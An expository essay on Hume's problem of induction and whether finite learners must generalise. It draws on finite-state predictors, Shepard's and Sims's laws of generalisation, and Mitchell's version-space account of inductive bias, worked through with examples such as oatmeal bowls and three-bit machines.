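# The problem of induction for finite learners

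## Hume's problem and the argument from finiteness

The problem of induction is the question of what, if anything, justifies inferring the unobserved from the observed. Bread has nourished people in the past, and almost everyone who buys a loaf today expects it to nourish them too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 and again in 1748 that no reasoning supports the step from the earlier loaves to the new one. Some philosophers have since proposed answers, and others have accepted that there is none.

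Psychologists and computer scientists who study learning often start from the fact that an animal or a machine has limited memory, so it cannot store a separate response for every possible situation. It has to apply to new situations what it learned in old ones, or what evolution or an engineer built into it. Some kind of induction therefore seems unavoidable for any such system, and this claim is close to a theorem once its terms are clear. A further claim, that a practice nobody can avoid needs no defence, would answer Hume if it were true.

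### Hume's dilemma

In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea* (*Treatise of Human Nature*, Book 1, part 3, section 6), Hume starts from the way the mind passes from a thing present to the senses to one that is absent, as when someone sees a flame and expects heat. Nobody could discover the heat by inspecting the idea of the flame, so the expectation must come from experience of past flames. Hume asks whether experience produces it through reason or through the imagination. If through reason, the reasoning needs the principle that instances we have not experienced resemble those we have, which commentators call the Uniformity Principle. Hume then considers what kind of argument could support this principle, and he recognises only two kinds.

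A demonstrative argument, such as a proof in geometry, establishes something whose denial is a contradiction. The Uniformity Principle can be denied without contradiction. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry* (1748), Hume asks his reader to imagine a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other respect, yet tastes of salt or feels like fire. Such a body would be very odd, but its description contains no contradiction. We can conceive of a change in the course of nature in the same way, so no demonstration can rule it out.

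That leaves what Hume calls probable arguments, which concern matters of fact and draw on experience. Every argument from past experience to a new case relies on the assumption that new cases resemble old ones. Arguing that nature will remain uniform because it has been uniform so far is therefore circular, or in Hume's words, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question".

Hume also considers whether hidden causes could justify induction. Perhaps bread nourishes because of some power in it, and past meals have shown that the power is there. He grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that past meals show at most that those particular loaves had the power at those times. Concluding that another loaf of the same colour and texture has it too is another inference from the observed to the unobserved, and any appeal to further experience is open to the same objection.

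The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets the argument out in eight numbered premises and shows that the Uniformity Principle is dispensable, since the dilemma applies directly to the inference that the next piece of bread will be nourishing. The most disputed premise is the last, which says that an inference is unjustified if no chain of reasoning leads from its premises to its conclusion. Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, restates the problem as the question of what argument could show that induction is reliable, meaning that it usually leads from true premises to true conclusions. In this version, the first half of the dilemma holds almost by definition, because no deductive argument from the information we have can settle a question whose answer requires information we lack.

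Hume's own text, however, leaves a gap. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, points out that Hume never considers whether mathematical probability, starting from a priori principles, could show that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Millican thinks the prospect highly questionable, but Hume's example of snow that tastes of salt does not rule it out, since an event can be conceivable and very unlikely.

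### Explaining, describing and justifying

Three closely related questions come up in these texts. One is why people and animals make inductive inferences at all. Hume's answer is custom. After we have often felt heat from flames, we expect heat when we see one. We do this without any argument, and can no more help it than we can help loving a benefactor. This explanation is psychological. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Don Garrett and David Owen read Hume's whole argument as psychological too, as a claim about which mental process produces the inference. Millican disagrees, holding that Hume's doubts are genuinely sceptical but that he could still build a science of induction on custom. Whoever is right about Hume, explaining why someone has an expectation does not give a reason to trust it. For example, we can explain why a gambler expects red after five blacks, but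 the explanation does not make red more likely.

A further question is which inferences a given creature makes. "Expect the future to resemble the past" yields no prediction unless we specify in what respect. Hume observed that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, call this the problem of describing induction and treat it as the companion of the problem of justifying it. Their example is a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not each morning. After two bad mornings, one rule predicts a third bad bowl. A second rule predicts a tasty bowl because the last two were bad. A learner who follows it is counterinductive, meaning that it expects the opposite of the pattern observed so far. A third rule predicts a tasty bowl whatever has happened before. Each is a complete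 rule for getting from data to a prediction. We can fully describe which rule somebody follows without addressing Hume's dilemma.

Hume's question of what justifies any of these inferences remains. I use "justification" narrowly to mean a reason to think a method reliable or preferable, as distinct from an explanation of why anyone uses it.

### The argument in steps

A finite learner is a system with limited memory and a limited set of responses, whose responses can change with experience. Its history at a given moment is the whole sequence of observations it has received so far. It groups situations, or histories, when it treats different ones the same way. The argument from finiteness, stated below in these terms, is a reconstruction that should not be attributed in full to any single author.

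1. A learner has limited memory and a limited set of responses.
2. The situations it might face are unlimited in number, or far more numerous than its memory can distinguish.
3. It therefore gives the same treatment to some different situations, including situations it has never met.
4. It therefore behaves as if those situations were alike in what matters.
5. To behave in this way is to have a hypothesis about cases it has not observed.
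6. To have such a hypothesis is to be committed to it.
7. Every finite learner must have some commitment of this kind, so having one is justified.

The opening steps of the argument mostly involve counting. The steps from grouping to hypothesis, from behaving "as if" to being committed, and from being committed to being justified all need a defence.

Parts of the argument have already been published. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend the claim, familiar in machine learning since Tom Mitchell's 1980 work, that any fixed rule from data to conclusions must have an inductive bias, which makes it choose one generalisation over another when both fit the data. Even a rule with unlimited memory would need such a bias. A learner with limited memory also cannot set its responses to different cases one by one.

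### What is finite

Suppose a device has a sensor of ten binary pixels and two possible responses. The sensor can produce 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 different frames, so at least 512 of them must get the same response. Having finitely many responses therefore forces the device to group frames, but it doesn't determine how, since there are 2<sup>1,024</sup> ways to assign the two responses to the 1,024 frames.

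Limited memory restricts the choice further. Over 100 steps the same sensor can produce 2<sup>1,000</sup> histories, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros. Recording any one of them takes only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, but no memory could hold a table with a separately adjustable response for every history, because that table would need 2<sup>1,000</sup> entries. A device with *B* bits of storage has at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> internal configurations and can therefore follow at most 2<sup>*B*</sup> different rules. When *B* is far smaller than the number of histories, the responses to those histories cannot all vary independently.

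If the device keeps running past 100 steps, even the plain record eventually outgrows any fixed memory. Two different histories must then leave the device in the same internal state, and whatever inputs follow, it will respond to them the same way after either history. This is a stronger kind of grouping than a shared response at one moment.

The argument therefore requires only a very large number of situations, not an infinite number. A device that had gone through a new 100-step history every nanosecond since the Big Bang would have met fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> such histories.

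The sensor is finite too, but this has a different effect. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) treats each piece of data as an element of a finite set of possible observations, which defines the distinctions the learner can perceive. Our device has only 1,024 possible readings, so unlimited variety must come from longer and longer histories and from differences in the outside world that the sensor does not register. A larger memory would help with the histories, but it would not help distinguish two loaves, one wholesome and one poisoned, that produce the same reading, because the sensor has grouped them before memory comes into play. Hume's worry about bread has this form, since he asks whether loaves with the same colour and consistence also have the same hidden powers.

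### Responding to the same thing again

A learner can't avoid grouping situations by responding only when exactly the same one recurs, because a situation described finely enough, with its date, never recurs. Even treating Tuesday's loaf as the same thing as Monday's means ignoring the day. The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987) argued that psychology's first general law should be a law of generalisation because an individual is unlikely to meet any object or situation twice in exactly the same form and context. Hume had said that past experience gives direct information about "those precise objects only, and that precise period of time".

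The closest published work to the whole argument, He and Wu's preprint on spatial memory, *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), relies on this point. It defines a learner's situation as everything its next action depends on, and compares two learners that repeat a string of symbols in reverse. The first stores each symbol under its position. If its training strings had at most 40 symbols, position 41 is new to it, and nothing in its training determines what it does there. The second raises a counter as it listens and lowers it as it answers. To answer, it looks up what it heard when the counter last had its current value. It uses only whether two counter values are the same, not the values themselves. This learner has only eight possible situations. It encounters all of them on strings of length two, and no new ones at length 500.

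He and Wu conclude from this that any learner whose answers depend on a quantity that keeps taking new values, such as a position, a count or a date, has a possible twin that agrees with it on all the training inputs but answers differently on some longer one. They contrast this with a learner that registers only sameness and difference, and otherwise has finitely many states and records. For such a learner, for every task there is a finite input size such that success up to that size guarantees success on everything its memory can hold.

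That is a strong result, but it does not answer Hume, because the sufficient size depends on the task. If the correct answers changed at strings of a million symbols, the examples would have to be longer than that to expose a learner that had missed the change. A learner cannot tell from a perfect record whether its examples have reached the size that guarantees success. The theorem explains how a finite system can settle on a response to cases it has never met, but whether that response is right still depends on what those cases are like.

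### Fixed grouping and learning

An ordinary thermostat groups temperatures by turning the heating on at every temperature below 19 degrees and off at every temperature above. An engineer chose this grouping, and nothing that happens in the room changes it, so the thermostat will keep applying it even if it suits the house badly.

A thermostat that lowers its threshold a little whenever someone overrides it is a very simple learner, because feedback from one case changes its response to others. An override on Monday evening at 18.5 degrees changes what the device does on Wednesday morning at 18.4. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one raises the question of how far the effect of one override should spread, whether to all evenings, to all days, or only to Mondays. Some answer is built into the way the device adjusts itself. That answer cannot have come entirely from the overrides, because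 the device needs one before it can learn anything from the first override.

Whether a device counts as fixed or as a learner depends partly on how we describe it. If we treat a deterministic learner as a rule from whole histories to responses, the rule never changes, so the learner is as fixed as the thermostat and only takes more of the past into account. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* shows the same difficulty in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward.

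The 2023 paper explains that, by the usual definition, an agent has converged when its behaviour or performance in each state of its environment stops changing. The definition becomes much less clear when we consider the agent's own internal state, which may keep changing as part of a settled routine. So we can look for a learner's assumptions in the rule by which it revises its responses, as well as in its present responses.

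### The steps that need a defence

Grouping may not amount to having a hypothesis. *Learning and projectibility* argues that much learning is nonverbal, so it is inappropriate to formulate inductive problems in terms of statements. A pigeon that pecks at a new shade of green, for example, has not asserted anything about greens. But Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, give a single mathematical account of generalisation that does not distinguish in principle between deliberate inferences, such as a judgement about healthy hormone levels, and automatic ones, such as a bird's response to worms that may be good to eat.

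A modest definition avoids the disagreement. In this report, a learner's inductive hypothesis is whatever would have to be true of unobserved cases for the learner's treatment of them to be right. The learner need not believe the hypothesis or be able to state it. The hypothesis can be a general law, but it can also be a claim about a single case, such as the next swan. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* notes that induction once meant inferring general claims like "All swans are white" from particular swans, and that the word now covers far more.

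This definition has two limitations. It needs a standard of rightness, so it does not apply to a stone, which rolls down every slope in the same way but has no right or wrong way to roll. It also yields weaker hypotheses than one might expect. Someone who carries the same umbrella in heavy rain and in fierce sun does not take rain and sun to be alike. She needs only that the umbrella is useful in both. In the fourth step of the argument, "alike in what matters" can therefore mean only that the same response suits both cases.

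The move from "as if" to commitment is harder to defend. A candidate who ticks B on every multiple-choice question she cannot answer behaves as if B were always correct, but she ticks it only because she has to tick something, and she would not bet on it. Many finite learners are in the same position in many cases they have not met, because a device with two responses must produce one of them even when nothing in its experience is relevant. On Hume's account, a belief is partly an idea that custom has tied to a present impression, which would narrow the gap between behaviour and commitment for human beings. But a response can still occur without the belief, as it does when the candidate ticks B.

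Success over a wide range of tasks would be better evidence of commitment than a single response. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives from a theorem that training an agent to generalise across a wide range of real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If an agent has guaranteed performance on many long tasks, it starts to sound evasive to say that it merely behaves as if the world were so. But neither the candidate who ticks B nor a thermostat has such a record. They are committed only in the weaker sense that their treatment of unobserved cases will fail if those cases are not as it requires, whatever they believe, and even if they believe nothing.

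Even full commitment would leave the last step unsupported. Suppose one device always predicts the bit it has just observed, and another always predicts the opposite bit. Each needs one bit of memory, groups an unlimited number of histories, and has a hypothesis about cases it has not met. On a run of identical bits, the first is always right and the second always wrong, while on a strictly alternating sequence the reverse is true. The argument from finiteness applies equally to both devices, so it cannot be a reason to prefer either. At most it shows that a learner cannot be blamed for having some hypothesis or other, since nobody can reasonably demand that it have none.

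Another reason to doubt that finiteness could answer Hume is that a learner with unlimited memory would still face his problem. Even a perfect record of every loaf that anyone has ever eaten would not include tomorrow's loaf. Huber says that the problem of induction arises only because we have cognitive limitations and ends, since an omniscient being would already know whether induction is reliable, and a being without curiosity or other cognitive ends would have no need to ask. But the limitation he has in mind is missing information, not limited memory.

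## A predictor with eight memory states

We can check the step from grouping to hypothesis exactly for a machine that reads a sequence of bits and guesses each one before it arrives. A deterministic finite-state predictor has a fixed number of internal states, here eight. Each state has one prediction, 0 or 1. A transition table gives the next state for each combination of current state and incoming bit. The table never changes, but different histories can put the machine into different states, so its predictions depend on what it has observed. Three bits of memory are enough to record the current state.

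### Eight classes of histories

Every history leaves the machine in one of its eight states, so the states sort all possible histories into at most eight classes. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 histories of length 0 to 10, so at least one class contains 256 or more of them. Like any predictor with a fixed memory, the machine makes the same predictions after two histories in the same class whenever the same observations follow.

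Two histories are equivalent under a rule for predicting the next bit if the rule makes the same prediction after both, and still does so whenever the same bits are added to each. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 implies that a finite-state machine can carry out the rule if and only if there are finitely many classes of equivalent histories. The smallest such machine has one state for each class, because it needs to distinguish only histories that lead to different later predictions. Since the classes depend only on the rule's predictions, they can be counted without examining the machine's internal workings.

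These classes need not depend on recent events. A two-state machine can predict 1 when the history contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. It puts the history "1" in the same class as any thousand-bit history with an odd number of ones.

### Being right for ever

Smith (2016), in *Prediction of Infinite Words with Automata*, says that a predictor "masters" a sequence if it makes no more errors after some point. Suppose our eight-state machine masters a sequence. Once its errors stop, each bit matches its prediction. The current state determines the prediction, and therefore the next bit, so it also determines the next state. Because there are only eight states, the machine must return to an earlier state within eight steps, and it then repeats the same cycle. Its predictions repeat with it, and so does the sequence they match. The machine can therefore master only sequences that eventually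 repeat with a period of at most eight.

The proof also shows that an *n*-state machine can get at most *n* futures entirely right, because feeding the machine its own predictions from any one state produces exactly one infinite continuation. The machine can eventually predict infinitely many sequences without error, since many different beginnings lead to the same state, but all of these sequences end in one of those continuations. If being right means never erring again, then the machine's inductive hypothesis at each moment is the single, complete future that follows from its current state, and we can read it off the transition table.

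So no finite-state predictor masters every repeating sequence. Smith proves this directly, using long runs. An eight-state machine that has correctly predicted nine zeros in a row has been in some state twice during the run. It will therefore keep predicting zeros as long as they arrive, and will miss the 1 that ends the run. If the sequence repeats such runs forever, the machine will miss the 1 every time.

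### The three-bit machine and its twin

One machine stores the last three bits and predicts that the next bit will match the oldest of them. It has eight states, one for each combination of three bits. A second machine stores the same three bits and predicts the opposite. The table shows the continuation each machine must receive to be right from then on.

| Last three bits | Three-bit machine | Its twin |
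|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000000… | 111000… |
| 001 | 001001… | 110001… |
| 010 | 010010… | 101010… |
| 011 | 011011… | 100011… |
| 100 | 100100… | 011100… |
| 101 | 101101… | 010101… |
| 110 | 110110… | 001110… |
| 111 | 111111… | 000111… |

After the first three bits, the three-bit machine makes no errors on the eight sequences whose period divides three, while the twin is wrong at every step. The eight sequences the twin learns are the two alternating ones and the six that begin at different points in the repeating pattern 000111. On 010101…, for example, the twin is right at every step after the third and the three-bit machine is wrong, because each bit is the opposite of the one three steps back.

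The twin predicts the opposite of the bit from three steps earlier, so it is usually described as counterinductive. But anyone who had watched 000111000111… for an hour would make the same predictions and call this induction. Whether the twin follows the pattern or defies it depends on which feature of the past we compare with the future. Having eight states forces a machine to have some hypothesis, but not to predict that the future will resemble the past in any particular respect.

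Every deterministic predictor also has sequences on which it is always wrong. We can construct one by feeding the machine the opposite of each prediction. The state again determines the next bit, so the sequence eventually repeats with a period of at most eight, the same limit as for the sequences the machine predicts correctly. For the three-bit machine, 010101… is one sequence on which every prediction is wrong.

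### Being right most of the time

Requiring a machine to be right forever is strict. A one-state machine that always predicts 0 is wrong only a tenth of the time on any sequence in which one bit in ten is a 1, and most such sequences never settle into a repeating pattern. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) uses a less strict standard. It defines the finite-state predictability of a sequence as the smallest fraction of errors that finite-state predictors can approach on it in the long run. This fraction ranges from 0, for perfect prediction, to 1/2, for a sequence on which no such machine does better than guessing. The paper makes no assumption about where the sequence comes from.

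To calculate how well a given set of states can predict a sequence, we run the machine over the sequence and group the bits by the state the machine was in just before each one. The best prediction for a state is the bit that followed it more often, and each occurrence of the other bit is an error. Under this standard, the machine's hypothesis is much weaker than a description of the complete future, because it requires only that the predicted bit follow each state more often than not.

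Even this partial success depends on regularity in the sequence. Feder and colleagues show that a sequence is totally unpredictable for finite-state machines if and only if such machines cannot compress it. They also bound the error rate for sequences that can be partly compressed. If the best finite-state compression halves a sequence's length, the best finite-state predictor errs between about 11 and 25 per cent of the time.

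Even when recent bits are a poor choice of what to remember, a predictor that remembers enough of them can do almost as well as any machine with a fixed number of states. If its state is the last *k* bits and it makes the best prediction for each combination, its error rate is at most √(ln *S* / (2(*k* + 1))) above that of the best *S*-state machine. For *S* = 8, guaranteeing a gap of at most five percentage points takes a window of 415 bits, although a much shorter one is enough for many sequences.

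However, the bit that usually follows a state depends on the whole sequence, so the best predictions are known only in hindsight. A learner has to predict as it goes along.

### Tossing coins

The periodicity proof assumes that each state has a fixed prediction. A machine that tosses a coin to choose its predictions has no fixed continuation, so the proof does not apply to it. But a fair coin is wrong half the time in the long run on every sequence. More generally, a finite-state machine that never stops choosing its predictions at random has no chance of being right forever, because each random choice could be wrong.

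Randomness does protect against the worst sequences. Feder and colleagues describe a predictor that counts the zeros and ones so far, predicts whichever is more common, and tosses a coin if they are equal. On 010101… the counts are equal before every 0, so the predictor tosses a coin and gets half the zeros wrong. Before every 1, it has seen one more 0 than 1s, so it predicts 0 and gets all the ones wrong. Its average error rate is 75 per cent, although always predicting 0, or always predicting 1, would be wrong only half the time.

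Making the predictor's choice increasingly random as the counts approach equality removes the problem. On any sequence of 10,000 bits, the predictor's expected error rate is then at most about one percentage point above that of the better constant prediction. On the alternating sequence, that is at most about 51 per cent, which is lower than 75 per cent but still useless as prediction. The predictor also needs counters that grow with the sequence, so it isn't a finite-state machine. Meron and Feder (2004), in *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*, study predictors with a fixed number of states and derive bounds on their regret, which is how much more loss a predictor incurs than a given rival on the same sequence.

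Randomness can help more when the learner already knows a good deal about the source. In *Learning with Finite Memory*, Hellman and Cover (1970) consider a learner that must decide which of two probability distributions produces a series of independent observations. Suppose that a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. A learner with unlimited memory could count heads, and its probability of error would fall towards zero. For a learner with *m* states, Hellman and Cover's formula gives a lower limit of 1/(1.5<sup>*m*−1</sup> + 1) on the long-run error, which is 40 per cent for two states and about 5.5 per cent for eight.

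One machine that comes as close as we like to this limit has its states in a line. It moves up one state after heads and down one after tails. At either end, it ignores a flip that would move it away unless a rare random event happens at the same time. It therefore spends nearly all its time at the two ends. With the 60 per cent coin, a step up is 1.5 times as likely as a step down, and seven steps separate the ends, so the machine spends 1.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 17, times as long at the top as at the bottom. If it didn't require the random event, it would leave the correct end far more often.

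In *On Memory Saved by Randomization* (1971), Hellman and Cover show that randomisation can save an arbitrarily large amount of memory. For any number of states *m*, there are problems on which every deterministic *m*-state machine does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised machine with two states is almost always right. But Hellman's *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes* (1972) shows that, for any single problem, a fixed number of extra memory bits more than makes up for the lack of randomisation. Random choices can therefore substitute for memory, but the machine still relies on the assumption that one of two known coins is producing the data. The 5.5 per cent limit would not apply if the coin changed its bias every hour.

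### More memory or a smaller world

The proof also doesn't apply to a learner whose memory grows with its history. Smith describes a predictor with two reading heads on a stored record of the sequence. It predicts that the bit in front of the leading head will match an older bit under the trailing head. After every error the leading head moves one extra place, widening the gap. On 010101… the predictor starts with a gap of one, errs, widens the gap to two, and is right from then on. On any sequence that eventually repeats, the gap grows until the errors stop. They stop at the latest when both heads are in the repeating part and the gap is a multiple of the period.

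This predictor masters every eventually repeating sequence, which no finite-state predictor can do. It masters no other sequences, because if its errors stop, the sequence must match a shifted copy of itself from that point on. For example, it never stops making errors on a sequence with ones only at the square-numbered positions (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on). The extra memory widens its hypothesis from a few repeating patterns to repetition in general. Predictors that can run any computer program master many more sequences, though each still fails on some.

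The amount of evidence also limits how fast memory can grow. To match the best finite-state machine on every sequence, Feder and colleagues' predictor has to keep lengthening its window of recent bits, since a longer window might always do better. They show that the window can grow no faster than about the logarithm of the number of bits observed. A window of 20 bits has more than a million possible contents, and each must occur repeatedly before the predictor's counts become reliable. *On context-tree prediction of individual sequences* proves a related limit for predictors that sort the past into contexts. No predictor, even a randomised one, can match the best context-based rule on every sequence if the number of contexts grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, but a suitable predictor can if the number grows more slowly.

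A learner with room to store every history separately still has a reason to group them, because a history that has occurred only once doesn't show what usually follows it.

A clock can provide growing memory, since counting *n* observations takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) excludes machines whose transition table may change with time, because they use a clock without counting the memory needed to run it. If that memory isn't counted, three states are enough to tell two coins apart with an arbitrarily small probability of error, far below the minimum for three states without a clock.

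The remaining case is a world small enough to store in a table, where the machine doesn't need to group histories. If a sequence ends after three bits, the machine has to predict after only seven possible histories: the empty one, two of length one and four of length two. Seven states can keep these apart, so an engineer can choose each prediction independently. But each prediction is about a bit the machine has not observed, and could be wrong. Even in this world, the machine has hypotheses because it has to predict, whether or not its memory is limited.

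A table of recurring situations does not fully avoid generalizing, because a device with one entry for a red warning light still groups today's red light with yesterday's.

### Limited capacity and the cost of confusion

An eight-state machine puts two histories either in the same class or in different ones, whereas animals usually group things by degree. For example, a bird that got sick after eating a butterfly may nearly always avoid very similar butterflies and sometimes avoid slightly similar ones.

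Shepard proposed a law for how this tendency declines. He placed stimuli in a "psychological space", choosing the distances between them so that the probability of transferring a response from one to another was always the same function of distance. Across many experiments, this probability fell approximately exponentially, so each additional unit of distance multiplied it by about the same fraction.

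Shepard explained the law by what an animal might infer from a single experience. The stimulus lies in a region of the space where every stimulus has the same consequence, but the animal does not know the region's size or position. In one dimension, suppose the region is an interval of length *s*, equally likely to be in any position that includes the known stimulus. The probability that it also includes another stimulus at distance *d* is then 1 − *d*/*s* if *d* is less than *s*, and zero otherwise. Averaging over possible lengths gives a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. If the lengths have the probability density *μ*<sup>2</sup>*s*e<sup>−*μs*</sup>, the average is exactly e<sup>−*μd*</sup>. This explanation assumes that things with the same consequence lie close together. Tenenbaum and Griffiths later extended the approach to several examples and to stimuli that do not fit in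 a metric space.

In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), Sims derives a similar law from limited capacity. He treats perception as a channel that receives a stimulus *x* and delivers a perceived stimulus *y*. Identifying each of sixteen equally likely tones takes four bits, so a channel that carries only two bits must confuse some of them. Perceiving *x* as *y* incurs a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), and the best channel has the lowest average loss that its capacity allows. According to rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with such channels, the best channel's probability of delivering *y* when the stimulus is *x* is proportional to *p*(*y*)e<sup>*sL*(*x*,*y*)</sup>, where *p*(*y*) is the overall frequency with which *y* is perceived and *s* is a negative number that moves towards zero as capacity falls.

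Shepard had measured generalisation between two stimuli by multiplying the probabilities of confusing them in each direction, dividing by the product of the probabilities of identifying each correctly, and taking the square root. When Sims puts the best channel into this formula, the overall frequencies cancel. If the costs are symmetric and correct perception has zero cost, the strength of generalisation is e<sup>*sL*(*x*,*y*)</sup>, which falls exponentially with the cost of the confusion. This gives Shepard's law if cost equals psychological distance, and a Gaussian curve if cost grows with the square of that distance.

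Sims applied the model to nine published experiments in which people identified tastes, shapes, vibrations, stiffness, loudness, musical timbres, colours, consonants and line lengths. The model reproduced both the full tables of confusions and the exponential curve, with root-mean-square errors of 0.011 and 0.013 on scales from 0 to 1. This close fit is weaker evidence than it looks because Sims estimated the costs from the same confusions used to test the model.

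His other tests are more informative. In an experiment from 1955, listeners identified consonants at six levels of noise. Sims assumed that noise reduces the information reaching the listener without changing the severity of each error. From this he predicted the steepness of each curve without adjusting any parameter, and the observed slopes were close to his predictions. In another experiment, people lost more points for overestimating the loudness of a tone than for underestimating it. The inferred severity of errors was clearly asymmetric in this condition and symmetric when the penalties were equal.

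Sims also tested the JPEG image format, which saves space by altering pixels in ways that people are unlikely to notice. He could find its error penalties by inspecting the algorithm instead of inferring them from its confusions. The confusions between pixel values again followed an exponential curve. JPEG does not infer which things share a consequence, so the exponential pattern does not require Shepard's explanation.

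The exponential pattern may not require Sims's explanation either. Frank (2018), in *Measurement invariance explains the universal law of generalization for psychological perception*, derives it from a few invariances that he argues any perceptual scale must have. He also notes that exceptions to the law are often Gaussian. If Frank is right, an exponential curve is poor evidence that a perceptual system uses its capacity efficiently, and the experiments with noise and penalties matter more than the shape of the curve. Fang and Sims (2025), in *Humans learn generalizable representations through efficient coding*, added efficient coding to a model of how people learn from rewards and generalise to new situations.

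Tolerating confusion between stimuli can also save a great deal of perceptual capacity. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, model organisms in large environments where the penalties for confusing stimuli are random. An organism that needs high accuracy requires more capacity as its environment becomes more complex, but if its mistakes do little harm and it can accept lower accuracy, the capacity it needs stops depending on the number of environmental states.

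The organism's surroundings determine how harmful each mistake is, and Sims's derivation takes those harms as given. A bird may have learned or inherited a tendency to confuse two kinds of butterfly because both have always been edible. If one kind becomes poisonous, the same confusion becomes dangerous, and the bird's limited capacity gives it no reason to expect the change.

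## A concept learner with no preference among hypotheses

An eight-state predictor or a noisy perceptual channel groups things as it does because of how it is built, which is no evidence that the grouping is right. A more cautious learner would keep every hypothesis that fits its data and favour none of them. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) concluded that such a learner could only repeat the examples it had already seen.

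### The version space

Sterkenburg and Grünwald use oatmeal again for an example small enough to check by hand. This time the learner can inspect whether a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or odourless before tasting it, which makes 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 kinds of bowl. If these features determine whether a bowl is tasty, a hypothesis labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 hypotheses.

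Suppose the learner has tasted six of the eight kinds. All four cold kinds were bad, while the hot, dull, odourless kind and the hot, bright, reeking kind were tasty. The learner's version space, the set of all hypotheses that fit the examples, began with 256 members and now has four, one for each way of labelling the two untried hot kinds.

On each untried kind, two of the four hypotheses give the label "tasty" and two give "bad". More data would not break the tie on the kinds that remain untried. If we switch the label that any hypothesis in the version space gives to one untried kind, the altered hypothesis still fits every example, so it is in the version space too. The hypotheses therefore form pairs that disagree only about that kind. Tasting a seventh kind leaves two hypotheses, and they disagree about the eighth. The learner doesn't need to store its version space, because a list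 of the bowls it has tasted contains the same information.

A second learner gets the same six examples but considers only conjunctions, such as "hot" or "hot and dull". For each of the three features, a conjunction requires one value, requires the other, or ignores the feature. That makes 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 hypotheses, or 28 with "no bowl is tasty". Only "hot" fits the examples. The two tasty bowls differ in colour and smell, so the hypothesis cannot mention either, and it must mention heat because the cold bowls were bad. The learner therefore labels both untried kinds tasty. It can reach this conclusion from the same examples only because it ruled out 228 hypotheses before seeing any of them.

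The two learners differ in their inductive bias, a term that implies no fault. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) define bias as a departure, good or bad, from some standard of symmetry. One of their examples is the unequal treatment of theories, which every inductive inference needs.

Riddle (1999), in course notes on concept learning, defines a learner's inductive bias more exactly as any minimal set of assertions that, together with the training examples and the description of a new instance, logically implies the label the learner gives. For the conjunction learner, the assertion is that the true concept is one of its 28 hypotheses. From this premise and the training examples, we can deduce that the hot, bright, odourless bowl is tasty. The premise is stronger than the learner's current inductive hypothesis, which requires only that the two untried kinds be tasty,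 because the premise has to cover what the learner would do after any sample.

The learner can sometimes detect that a restriction of this kind is false. If it tastes the hot, bright, odourless bowl and finds it bad, no conjunction fits and the version space is empty. But if nobody serves that bowl, the learner won't discover the mistake. The learner that began with all 256 hypotheses will always have at least one left, whatever it tastes.

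### No answer and an answer of one half

A learner without preferences could respond to an untried bowl in two very different ways, by giving no answer or by forecasting a probability of one half.

Suppose a learner gives an answer only when all the hypotheses in its version space agree. If it started with all 256 hypotheses and the three features do determine whether a bowl is good, it is never wrong. Nothing about the untried kinds could make it wrong to give no answer, so by the definition of an inductive hypothesis it has none about them. Mitchell's argument therefore proves only that a learner needs a hypothesis about what it has not observed in order to give an answer about it. The learner does still make one assumption, that tomorrow's hot, dull, odourless bowl will be as good as the one it tasted.

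The learner's silence also must not be treated as an answer. If the cook serves every bowl the learner doesn't object to, saying nothing has the same effect as saying "tasty", and it is a mistake whenever the bowl is bad. Similarly, a smoke alarm that stays quiet when its reading is unclear gives the household the same signal as when it has found no smoke. In these cases the learner has a default answer, even if whoever wired up the device chose it.

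Someone who forecasts a tasty bowl with probability one half every morning, whatever has happened before, is already committed to treating all sequences of tasty and bad bowls as equally probable. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered this distribution in 1950 and rejected it because it amounts to never letting past experience influence expectations. Schurz (2020) states in *Meta-Induction* that if *k* of the first *n* cases had some property, the probability that the next one has it is still 1/2, for every *k* and *n*. Even after a thousand tasty bowls in a row, the forecaster would bet on the next one at even odds.

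This apparently modest position includes some very confident beliefs. A person who holds that all sequences of 1,000 mornings are equally probable must be more than 99.8 per cent confident that between 45 and 55 per cent of the bowls will be tasty. For infinite sequences, the person must be certain in advance that the world is irregular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite Schurz's observation that the uniform distribution gives probability one to sequences in which the long-run share is exactly one half and which no computer program can generate.

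A forecaster can start at one half without making this assumption. Another forecaster might treat every long-run share of tasty bowls as equally likely, and regard the mornings as independent once the share is fixed. Her first forecast is also one half, but after *k* tasty bowls in *n* mornings it is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so ten tasty bowls in a row raise it to 11/12.

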